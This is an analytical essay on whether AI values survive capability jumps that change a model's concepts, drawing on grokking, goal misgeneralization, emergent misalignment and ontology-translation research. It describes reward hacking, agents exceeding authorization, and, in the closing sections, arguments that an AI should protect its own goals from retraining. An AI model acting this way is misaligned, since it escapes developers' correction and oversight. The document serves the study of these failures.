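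But training would also have needed a detectable change to correct. While the circuit formed, the network's answers to the training pairs stayed right and its answers to the unseen pairs stayed mostly wrong, so someone who judged only the answers would have seen no change for 8,000 epochs. The internal measures would have shown the circuit forming, but the researchers could construct them only after working out which frequencies the finished network uses. They acknowledge that the measures are specific to small networks and one task, and that they have no general way to predict when a jump will come. So hidden progress gives developers time to respond only if they can detect it without already knowing what the new concept will be.

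The hidden period also depends on the training conditions. The network didn't grok without regularization, such as weight decay. With enough data, it improved suddenly on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs, with no long delay between them.

### Jumps in reasoning and in word formation

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, looked for the same kind of jump in questions about real-world facts. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on single facts, such as the Louvre being in France, and on questions that combine two or more of them. Earlier work had suggested that grokking needs at least 3.6 such questions for each single fact, but their Wikipedia-based question set had only about one for every two facts, so they used a language model to write more. For comparison questions, such as whether two landmarks are in the same country, they expanded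 the data from 120 single facts to 1,000 and from 60 questions to 8,000.

Researchers tested a network on facts it had learned individually but never used in a combined question. On comparisons, its accuracy jumped late in training and reached 96%, while a network that hadn't grokked reached 59%. On questions that chain facts together, such as the nationality of someone's spouse, its accuracy reached 93% when the facts had appeared in other chains during training, but only 7%, with no late jump, when they hadn't.

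The jump in comparisons looks more like a new procedure than like new concepts. To compare two landmarks, the network needs to look up both countries and check whether they match, and it could do this with the concepts of landmark and country it had already learned from single facts. A network that had reorganized its whole picture of people and places would presumably have improved at chaining facts too. Abramov and colleagues also found that false synthetic facts could help, because they force the network to rely on how facts are related instead of on memorized content. This evidence is indirect, though. They say that researchers only partly understand how the circuits behind such jumps form, and they did not test whether the network's old representation of "country" survived.

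*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a jump that could well involve new concepts, but gives even less information about the network's internals. Its model has 3.6 million parameters and learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At around step 250, the number of different non-words it produces peaks and then collapses. In the same period, the average length of its correct words rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. Early on it often writes "y" and briefly "yo", and then "you" replaces both. The ordinary loss curves show no such break.

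All these measurements come from the text the model wrote, so they don't show whether it switched from representing letters to representing words. The paper calls the change an internal reorganization, but lists the connection to internal representations among its open questions. A model that had gradually learned which letter follows which might also start producing whole words quite suddenly, once it got most of the letters right. Training a probe for words at several points during the run could help decide between these explanations.

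### New concepts within one context

The most direct evidence that a language model's concepts can reorganize quickly comes from the experiments in which Park and colleagues placed familiar words on an arbitrary grid. They tracked the change with a measure called *Dirichlet energy*:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the model's internal representation of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they aren't. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring words, and it falls as the model's internal arrangement comes to match the grid. (It would also fall if the model represented every word identically, but the researchers checked that this wasn't happening.)

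The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy started to climb quickly, so the internal change came first, as in the addition network. Park and colleagues also compared the accuracy curve with what a model would achieve by copying word pairs it had already seen, and copying couldn't explain the results. In a preliminary test, altering the representations along their main directions affected the model's ability to choose valid next words, which suggests it was using the new arrangement.

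Developers usually refit values by updating weights, so in the lag model *k* is zero until the context ends. An agent working on a long project could, in principle, form new concepts from what it reads and act on them before anyone trained it again. Hidden progress supports the gradualist's argument in grokking, but not here, because no training is running that could use it.

However, value training influences what happens in a context, because it shapes the weights that process the context. Developers could train the model to behave well in long tasks that redefine familiar terms. This would prepare it for some new concepts, but only the kinds the developers had thought of.

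The grid experiment also gives words arbitrary new roles, so a model that learns to put "apple" next to "sand" hasn't discovered anything about apples. The days of the week kept their strong order from pretraining as their main pattern, so a probe for that order would probably still have worked. Concepts such as harm and permission also have strong connections from pretraining, so they may behave more like the days of the week than like unrelated words. In that case, new concepts would appear alongside those the model's values depend on rather than replace them.

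### Do better models converge on the same concepts?

Even if a jump replaces a model's concepts, the new ones might be easy to translate into the old. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Better language models also matched vision models better. The researchers measured this by checking whether Wikipedia images that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model.

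Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. A larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which narrows the options further. Huh and colleagues also cite successful cases of *model stitching*, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. In one case, a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to describe images and answer questions about them. If such a simple map can carry concepts between systems trained on pictures and on text, one might well carry them between two versions of the same model.

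Recent tests have weakened the evidence for convergence without overturning it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures of similarity inflate the scores of large models. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score tends to be higher for deeper models even if they have nothing in common.

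To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of items between models, recomputed the similarity each time, and counted only similarity above this chance level. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still matched in which items are near each other, but not in how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this correction can remove the signs of overall convergence when researchers apply it to the best match across layers, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

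Agreement about neighbours would still help a developer translate the old model's concepts into the new model's. The developer could take examples that the old model treated as private information and see what lies near them in the new one. But a fixed weighted sum of internal states, like the simple reward models that Millidge describes, might stop giving sensible scores even if the models agreed about neighbours.

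Other studies question whether similar representations mean similar concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and reports that they represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. Untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity on centred kernel alignment and trained ones only 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared design and that training makes the models less alike. However, Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable without correction. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words on related topics together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. Those models may partly agree because they learned from text in which the same words occur together. *The Concept of Representation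 in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

The hypothesis also concerns similarity between strong models, whereas a capability jump takes a single model from weaker to stronger. Huh and colleagues found that strong models resemble one another while weak ones vary, so a model's representations could change a great deal during a jump even if all strong models end up with the same ones. Convergence would make it easier to translate between two strong models, but it is less informative about translating from the model before the jump to the model after it.

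An average over ordinary images and captions could also miss the changes that matter. Suppose two models agree on all ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 items, and then one model completely reclassifies ten items. Average agreement falls by only about two percentage points, half from those ten items and half from the items that used to have them as neighbours. If those ten were the examples that distinguish inferring a stranger's illness from looking up her address, a high similarity score would give little reassurance. Values also mostly concern what an action would bring about, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict the effects of actions.

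### How far the toy results reach

The addition network shows that training can replace a network's concepts and that a sudden rise in test accuracy can accompany the change. There are good reasons to doubt that the same would happen to the concepts a language model's values depend on. The network had one task, and its memorized answers had no other use once the trigonometric method worked, so weight decay could remove them without making its predictions worse. A language model uses a concept like "person" in many different predictions. If it suddenly improved at mathematics or fraud detection, it would still need the old concept nearly everywhere else. For this reason, which resembles Turner's argument about job security, wholesale replacement is the least likely form of ontology change.

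Splits and additions are easier to believe. A model could keep "company" for ordinary conversation and form a concept of common control for its work on accounts, as the model in the weekday experiment kept the usual order of the week and added another. Larger systems can also form many concepts in a fairly short stretch of training. Nanda and colleagues cite a study of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. The second premise therefore seems plausible for some gains, but these experiments don't show that it holds for the concepts behind a language model's values. None of the networks that researchers followed through a jump in training had been given values, and the Llama model that reorganized words on a grid was doing a task that didn't involve values.

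Developers could test the premise more directly by saving copies of a model at regular intervals during a late stage of reinforcement learning, after value training. They could train probes on the first copy for concepts such as person, permission and harm. If a skill jumped between two copies, they could check whether the old probes still worked on the later copy, using a simple map between the two copies' activations if necessary, and whether the later copy drew new distinctions within those concepts. If the probes still worked and no new distinctions appeared, this would count against the premise for that jump. If a concept had split, the developers would know which new cases to check the model's values on.

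## Whether learned values fail to follow the new concepts

The reply's third premise is that values don't carry over correctly by themselves when a capability jump splits a concept they depend on. A value may still carry over to the right successor concept, in which case the split would do no harm and nobody would need to refit anything.

### One concept becomes two

Imagine a model that looks after people and has a single concept for how they are doing, "the person is content". Value training has given this concept a weight of 1, so the model scores an outcome 1 if the person is content and 0 if not. After a jump, it has two concepts in place of the old one, "is well" and "looks content". In all its earlier training these coincided, because everyone who looked content was also well. The model's new score is

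*a* × (is well) + *b* × (looks content)

where each concept counts as 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. To match the old training, the weights only have to add up to 1, and many pairs do.

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | Well and looks content | Neither | Only looks content | Well but doesn't look it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

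All three pairs of weights give the same scores on every case from the old training, but they score a person who only looks content at 0, 1 and 0.5. With weights (0, 1), the model would score teaching people to hide their distress as highly as relieving it. So past value training doesn't determine which of the new concepts the model will value.

Continuing the same training wouldn't settle it either. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to how active its concept was. In the old cases both concepts are always equally active, so each update changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A model with weights (0, 1) makes no errors on those cases, so its weights wouldn't change. If the developers reset both weights to zero and retrained on the same cases, they would get (0.5, 0.5).

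That last result assumes that the network represents both concepts equally strongly. If the signal for "looks content" were twice as strong, training from zero would give someone who only looks content a score of 0.8, because the weight on that signal would grow twice as fast and each unit of that weight would add twice as much to the score. Appearances are usually easier to detect than wellbeing, so a model might well represent them more strongly.

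One new example would be enough to determine *a* and *b*. If a rater gives 0 to a person who only looks content, *b* must be 0 and *a* must be 1. But someone has to think of that case first. Without it, the value could still go to the right successor. The pair (1, 0) fits the old training as well as the others do, and a model could end up there for some other reason, such as what it learned about people in pretraining.

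### Agents whose training fits two goals

Experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, come close to this example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there). Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the reward never favoured one over the other, and the agent's preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it learns.

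They got a similar result in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

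When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *CoinRun* describes an agent that learned to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. That agent used an algorithm designed to extend concepts to new situations, so the result shows that a goal can carry over correctly without new feedback, but not that ordinary training makes this happen.

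Langosco and colleagues didn't retrain their agents for these tests, so the agents' concepts and values stayed the same. Changing the mazes and levels revealed that training had left the goal ambiguous. The results therefore support the reasoning about the split concept, but they can't show that a gain in capability would cause the split.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that with an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees in a small grid. The trees grew back faster when more of them were left, so the best policy was to chop fewer when they were scarce. The agent learned continuously, and the researchers never reset the grid. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became competent, it usually cut down every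 tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave small groups of trees alone.

In this case, the agent's own skill created a situation that its goal didn't fit, and the correction came late. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't return after the last one fell, the agent cut them all down and had no way to recover. In the original experiment, the agent's behaviour clearly changed and perhaps its values did too, but Shah and colleagues didn't examine whether its concepts had also changed. The agent also kept receiving a correct reward, an advantage that a deployed AI may lack. In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to follow an expert kept following a bot that led it the wrong way. It could observe its negative rewards, but it was no longer being trained, so they couldn't change its goal.

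Language models can do something similar within a prompt. The researchers showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The ten examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask something before you answer".

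### The case that values follow

Millidge concludes the opposite about language models, that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. He points out that reward models are small and work well, even though developers rarely put much effort into training them. He adds that language models can already tell ethical situations from unethical ones, and aren't obviously worse at it than humans.

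He next argues that an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will generally do fine. It can't treat uncertainty about how to build a bridge that way, because it has to get the details right for the bridge to stand.

He also thinks human life shows that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Few of our problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, while many come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it. Young children know whether they like what is happening to them, even when it is new, long before they can do much about it.

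Others add that language models already have rich human concepts, so their values can attach to something better than a crude proxy. A value attached to an abstract concept can also extend to new cases as the concept does. Suppose a model avoids helping people poison one another, then learns enough chemistry to recognize a thousand new poisons. If its value depends on the concept "poison", it should apply to each new substance once the model recognizes it as a poison, whereas a value that consists of a list of known substances would need further training for each addition. Most changes in a world model may be of this kind, in which case values would carry over without intervention.

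Millidge's argument from uncertainty can also handle the split concept. A cautious model could score each person under every pair of weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and use the lowest score. It would give a 1 only to someone who is well and looks content. It would undervalue someone who is well but looks miserable, but it would never give a high score to someone who only looks content. This works only if the model represents its value as ambiguous, which a model that has already settled on (0, 1) does not.

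His claim that judging is easier than producing is harder to apply. In the CoinRun experiments, one part of the network, the critic, learned to predict reward, while another, the actor, chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to assign high value to a location. These networks learned from pixels, not human text, so the result is only weak evidence against a claim about language models. But it shows that judging can go wrong, even when it is the easier task, if the training data don't distinguish between two candidate goals.

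The same distinction comes up in a discussion of *Advanced intro to AI alignment 2 what values may an AI learn*, about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world has a structure which any good model of it will share. One contributor argues that a critic models the reward signal rather than the world, so this structure constrains its concepts less. The critic draws on the world model's concepts, which makes it more likely to use them but doesn't force it to. In the split example, a good world model would contain both "is well" and "looks content", but that wouldn't determine how much weight the critic gives each.

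*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts much of what Millidge says about understanding. It doesn't expect the main obstacle to be AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want. A model could know that people meant "is well" and still have most of its weight on "looks content".

Millidge acknowledges that his argument doesn't settle how developers would instil values in the parts of a system that act from trained habit instead of explicit planning. He also warns that a system that optimizes directly against its reward model without restraint may find flaws in it, especially when the system can represent much more than the reward model can. He says this gap is typical of current systems. A capability jump could widen it, because the system might learn to distinguish looking content from being well while its reward model still doesn't.

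### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes presents the case for optimism with an example. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against anyone making one. People can easily have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, so if they can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences should cover abilities far beyond the AI's present ones.

This works well when an AI gains a new way to bring about something that people can already describe. It works less well when an invention separates features that the existing description combined. Suppose an AI designs a harmless virus that spreads from person to person and immunizes them against measles. People who oppose plagues wouldn't necessarily oppose this virus, because every plague so far has both spread without consent and made people ill, and this virus only spreads without consent. A person and an AI could each reason their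 way to an answer, but they might reach different ones.

Byrnes mainly answers that the optimistic argument assumes a motivation robust enough to survive repeated changes of ontology. If an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motivation can guide it in many different situations. But developers may have produced a motivation that only looks like this under the concepts and options the AI had in training. An AI capable of open-ended learning would change those concepts and options many times, and each change could make the motivation diverge from what its developers intended.

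The requirement is much harder to meet when the ontology changes repeatedly. Suppose a value has a 95% chance of carrying over correctly through each change that affects it, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving 20 changes in a row is only 36%. A gradualist would reply that the changes aren't independent, since whatever makes a value survive the first ten will probably help with the next ten. That seems right, but it means the value has to be robust to begin with, which Byrnes says we can't assume.

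Byrnes considers the hope that an AI would use its inventiveness only on the problems people give it and leave its own motives alone. Humans don't behave that way, as the video games in his story about Ev illustrate. An AI might likewise find new ways to satisfy its motivations that have little to do with its earlier helpful behaviour. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, and calls the hope "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

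Byrnes also describes an option that changes what "correctly" means in the third premise. People don't know what the next generation will value, yet most are content to leave the future to it. Developers could similarly give AIs social and moral drives like ours and accept whatever the AIs want after learning and reflection. Changes in values that came about this way would then not be failures. Byrnes doesn't expect present training methods to produce such AIs, and the option gives up on having values keep the meaning their developers intended.

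Neither side has an experiment in which a model's concepts changed and researchers checked whether its values followed. Byrnes acknowledges this, and Millidge's evidence comes from models whose concepts were fairly stable when their values were trained. Fine-tuning experiments can at least show how quickly values change and what else changes with them.

### Values that change without a jump

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's values broadly. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes and reproduces their experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called *emergent misalignment*. The OpenAI researchers found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in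 other fields, with 6,000 questions in each. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. So the code itself couldn't have been the cause. The model's behaviour seems to have depended on what sort of assistant would give such answers.

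*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model had a small set of internal directions associated with a persona, and fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data used them. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added the directions to a model that had never had the harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. So fine-tuning apparently made the model act on a concept of a bad character it already had, without needing to create a new one.

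*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tracks *features*, internal patterns that researchers extract from a network and label by the text that activates them. Fine-tuning changed the activity of only 7–27% of features, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to bypass restrictions became more active, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. This method could miss concepts that the features don't cover, but the evidence suggests that emergent misalignment changes a model's values while leaving its concepts mostly unchanged.

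Values can change quickly, since these models changed this much without any jump in capability. The lag model allows for this, because its updates remove a fixed fraction of the mismatch and that fraction can be large. If 6,000 examples are enough to reverse a model's values, a gradualist can fairly argue that a similar amount of good data might be enough to bring them into line with new concepts. The way the change spreads also supports the gradualist, because a value attached to a broad concept evidently can move as a whole.

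But the values changed in a way nobody had asked for, on subjects the training data never mentioned. If a model's values can change this quickly by accident, they might also quickly attach to the wrong new concept when an old one splits.

### How abruptly misalignment sets in

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this finding by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence. At regular points they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers.

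The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment, and its rate rose steeply soon after the risky training began, but they didn't find a consistent matching transition inside the network. The small set of weights they were training changed direction sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. The results were also sensitive to superficial features of the data. A model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

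The scoring may exaggerate how sudden the change is. Rao and colleagues followed earlier work in counting an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100 and its coherence score was above 50. If a model's typical alignment score slid steadily from 40 to 20, the rate of misaligned answers would stay low for a while and then rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same objection about emergent abilities. Rao and colleagues point out that researchers have no smooth, well-calibrated measure of alignment to use instead.

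Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual change. They compared misalignment with how well each model had learned its narrow training data. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. The two findings can both be right, because if the loss drops quickly early in training, misalignment that follows it smoothly will still look abrupt when plotted against training steps. Whether abrupt or gradual, the change takes one short round of fine-tuning, which is fast compared with the months between model releases.

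Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of the harmful training depended partly on the model's internal states beforehand. They could use those states, measured on a set of test questions, to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in the model's later alignment scores on the same questions. Training questions and test questions also shifted the model's internal states in similar directions, and more so when the two had overlapped to begin with. If values spread to new cases along existing similarities, then when a concept splits, a value attached to it might go to whichever new concept more closely resembles the old training examples. That concept could be the right one, but only if the resemblance tracks what people cared about.

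They built two training sets from answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, one with the highest-rated answer to each question and the other with the lowest-rated. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. Teaching a model chemistry from highly rated answers can apparently damage its values, perhaps because the new training undoes part of its earlier safety training. If so, the values decay without any change in the model's concepts, and better tests would be needed to distinguish this from the failure that the reply predicts.

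Ordinary safety tests may not detect either. Rao and colleagues saw little sign of misalignment on a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions. Work by Dubiński and colleagues, cited in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), found that after the bad data was diluted or harmless training was added, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training.

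### Reward hacking and ordinary post-training

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of such changes, because nobody has to supply harmful data. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the training task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment. Taylor and colleagues (2025, cited in Rao and colleagues) found that even hacking on harmless tasks generalized to misaligned behaviour.

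This is closer to the reply's scenario than flawed code is, because a model has to discover exploits, and better models will discover more of them. A gain in skill could therefore cause a change in values. But the findings are about behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether the model formed new concepts when its values changed. As with flawed code, it may have started to act on its existing concept of someone who cheats.

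Values also change during benign training. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning shifts a model's stances early and that preference training usually shifts them little. They also compared how different datasets affect the same model. They asked each saved copy of a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its classifications matched the researchers' own in 92% of a sample of 100.

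Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made it much more neutral about immigration. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed its neutrality but raised its average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions about immigration.

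Both versions started from the same pretrained network, and so from the same concepts, but ended with different values. This limits Millidge's point that once a model has a world model, it needs little extra learning to acquire values. A model may come to understand many people's values by learning a world model, but later training strongly affects which of them it expresses. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't get worse during fine-tuning, so a loss of ability can't explain the shift. Bhatia and colleagues didn't look for changes in the models' concepts. Most likely, the values changed and the concepts stayed much the same, though a stance on immigration is narrower than a value such as honesty.

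These experiments make it plausible that a value could attach to the wrong successor concept, since training often doesn't settle which of several candidates it attaches to, and small details of the data can favour one of them. They don't measure how often that would happen after an ontology change. In the game experiments the concepts probably stayed the same while the situation changed, and in the language-model experiments new training acted directly on the values. To test the third premise, researchers would have to teach a model a new distinction within a concept such as harm or permission, using data that contain no judgments about what is good or bad, and then see how it treats cases on each side of the distinction.

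### When a newer model does worse

A developer may find it hard to recognize such a failure from the outside. Suppose a company tests a new, more capable model before release and finds that it exceeds its authorization more often than the previous model did. The new model would then be worse on at least this part of alignment.

The test results alone wouldn't show that ontology change caused the failure. Someone who accepts the reply might see value lag here, because a more capable agent could come to distinguish the systems it has been told to use from the systems its passwords happen to open, and a trained respect for authorization might then attach to the wrong one. But there are simpler explanations. The newer model might be more persistent when a task is difficult, or better at finding ways around a restriction it fully understands. Its training may also have rewarded finishing tasks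 more than staying within limits.

Comparing two releases can't show which of these explanations is right. Researchers would also need to know whether the newer model drew distinctions about permission that the older one didn't, and whether its violations occurred mainly in cases where those distinctions mattered. If it overstepped just as often in clear cases, where someone had directly told it not to use a system, a split concept would be a poor explanation.

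## Whether values can be repaired after a jump

A value that attaches to the wrong new concept does lasting harm only if nobody corrects it in time. The reply's fourth premise is that nobody will. That premise would be false if the system could translate its own values into its new concepts, or if its developers could retrain it before the mismatch mattered.

### De Blanc's translation procedure

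De Blanc designed his procedure for an agent with an old model of its surroundings, which its programmers used to define its goal, and a new model that it now believes. Each model lists the possible states of the world, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what the agent's sensors would report in each state. The goal gives each state in the old model a score, or utility.

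The procedure looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state *s*, φ gives the probability that *s* corresponds to each old state *t*. The new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

*U*(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*)

To find φ, de Blanc also builds a second map in the other direction and judges the pair by how well each model can substitute for the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's result there, and translates the prediction back. With good maps, the result is close to the new model's direct prediction. The maps should also preserve what the sensors would report. De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a computer searches for the maps with the smallest total error.

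In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table below gives the map that de Blanc's program found. The last column adds a second goal, which isn't in his paper.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 (right end) | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
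|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition. No map between the corridors could be perfect, because they have different lengths. If the agent starts in the new middle cell and moves right, it will be in cell 4. But when it predicts the result of that move through the old model, using de Blanc's numbers, it assigns cell 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%.

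The second goal is harder to translate. If the programmers wanted the agent in old cell 2 because there was a switch one step from the left end, the new middle cell should have no value. If they only wanted the agent away from both ends, and cell 2 was as good a place as any, the middle cell should have the same value as cell 2. The procedure gives it half that value because it uses only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the programmers' reasons.

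This is a serious weakness when a concept splits. In the earlier example, someone who only looks content resembles a contented person in everything the agent can see. Unless the two lead to visibly different futures, a map that preserves sensor reports will match both to the old concept and give both the highest score. The translation would preserve the old model's predictions but misrepresent what people cared about.

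De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he wants to start work on the problem rather than settle it. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models divide time differently. Even for the corridor, his program got stuck on several different maps that small changes couldn't improve, and he reports the best of ten runs.

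He imagined that, before switching the agent on, programmers would use such a method to translate its goal into every ontology it might adopt. That would prevent value lag, but only if they could specify all those ontologies in advance. Nobody has written down even the initial ontology of a language model. Developers could instead fit a simple map from a new network's internal states to an old network's and apply the old reward model to the result. This would be far easier, but it would match new cases to old ones by resemblance.

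### An agent with a reason to keep its goals

A capable agent might translate its goal into a new world model better than a fixed procedure does, because it can think about what the goal was for. It also has a motive to try, since an agent that cares about some outcome will usually expect less of that outcome if its future self stops caring.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post, builds on this motive. It accepts that a sharp left turn would defeat many safety techniques, including those based on human feedback, but argues that a sufficiently safe goal would persist. Humans stopped serving genetic fitness but kept their own values, and now try to preserve them. An AI would likewise defend its goal and work out what it means in each new ontology, a process the post calls "goal translation".

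The post even argues that a sharp left turn would be good news. Without one, training could alter an AI's goals at every stage up to vast superintelligence. Developers would have to keep those goals aligned throughout, even after the AI had come to state them in concepts far beyond human understanding. If the AI instead starts protecting its own goals early, developers only have to align a system about as intelligent as they are. Gradualists expect continued training to keep values correct, whereas the post treats it as one of the things that could spoil them.

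Krakovna and colleagues rely on the same motive in what they consider the most promising plan for getting through a sharp left turn. Developers would first find a model that has beneficial goals and understands its own situation. The model would then preserve those goals through the turn, with some help from people. Because the plan relies mainly on the model, it could succeed even if the developers' tools for inspecting the model stopped working during the turn.

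The plan requires the model to think about its goals before its other abilities take off. Krakovna and colleagues think this is plausible, because predicting a change in your goals is easier than achieving them. Many people who plan badly can still foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A model with similar foresight might refuse to adopt new ways of thinking that it expected to corrupt its goals. But it could also miss subtle changes or fail to foresee where a modification would eventually lead. It might also need a deeper understanding of what people want than it could have before the turn.

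### By whose standard?

Even an agent that succeeds at all this preserves its values only by its own standard of what counts as a correct translation. One commenter on Krakovna and colleagues' plan objected that the danger lay in a system keeping its old goals, not dropping them. The system might then stop doing what people want, because those goals had only happened to produce good behaviour while it was weak.

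Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that a trading program that maximizes money could be perfectly safe if it noticed that money was only a stand-in for letting people satisfy their preferences. A third pointed out that the program would also have to choose people's preferences over money, when its training had rewarded money. If it cares about money itself, continuing to pursue money preserves its goal, even after it understands why its developers chose that goal.

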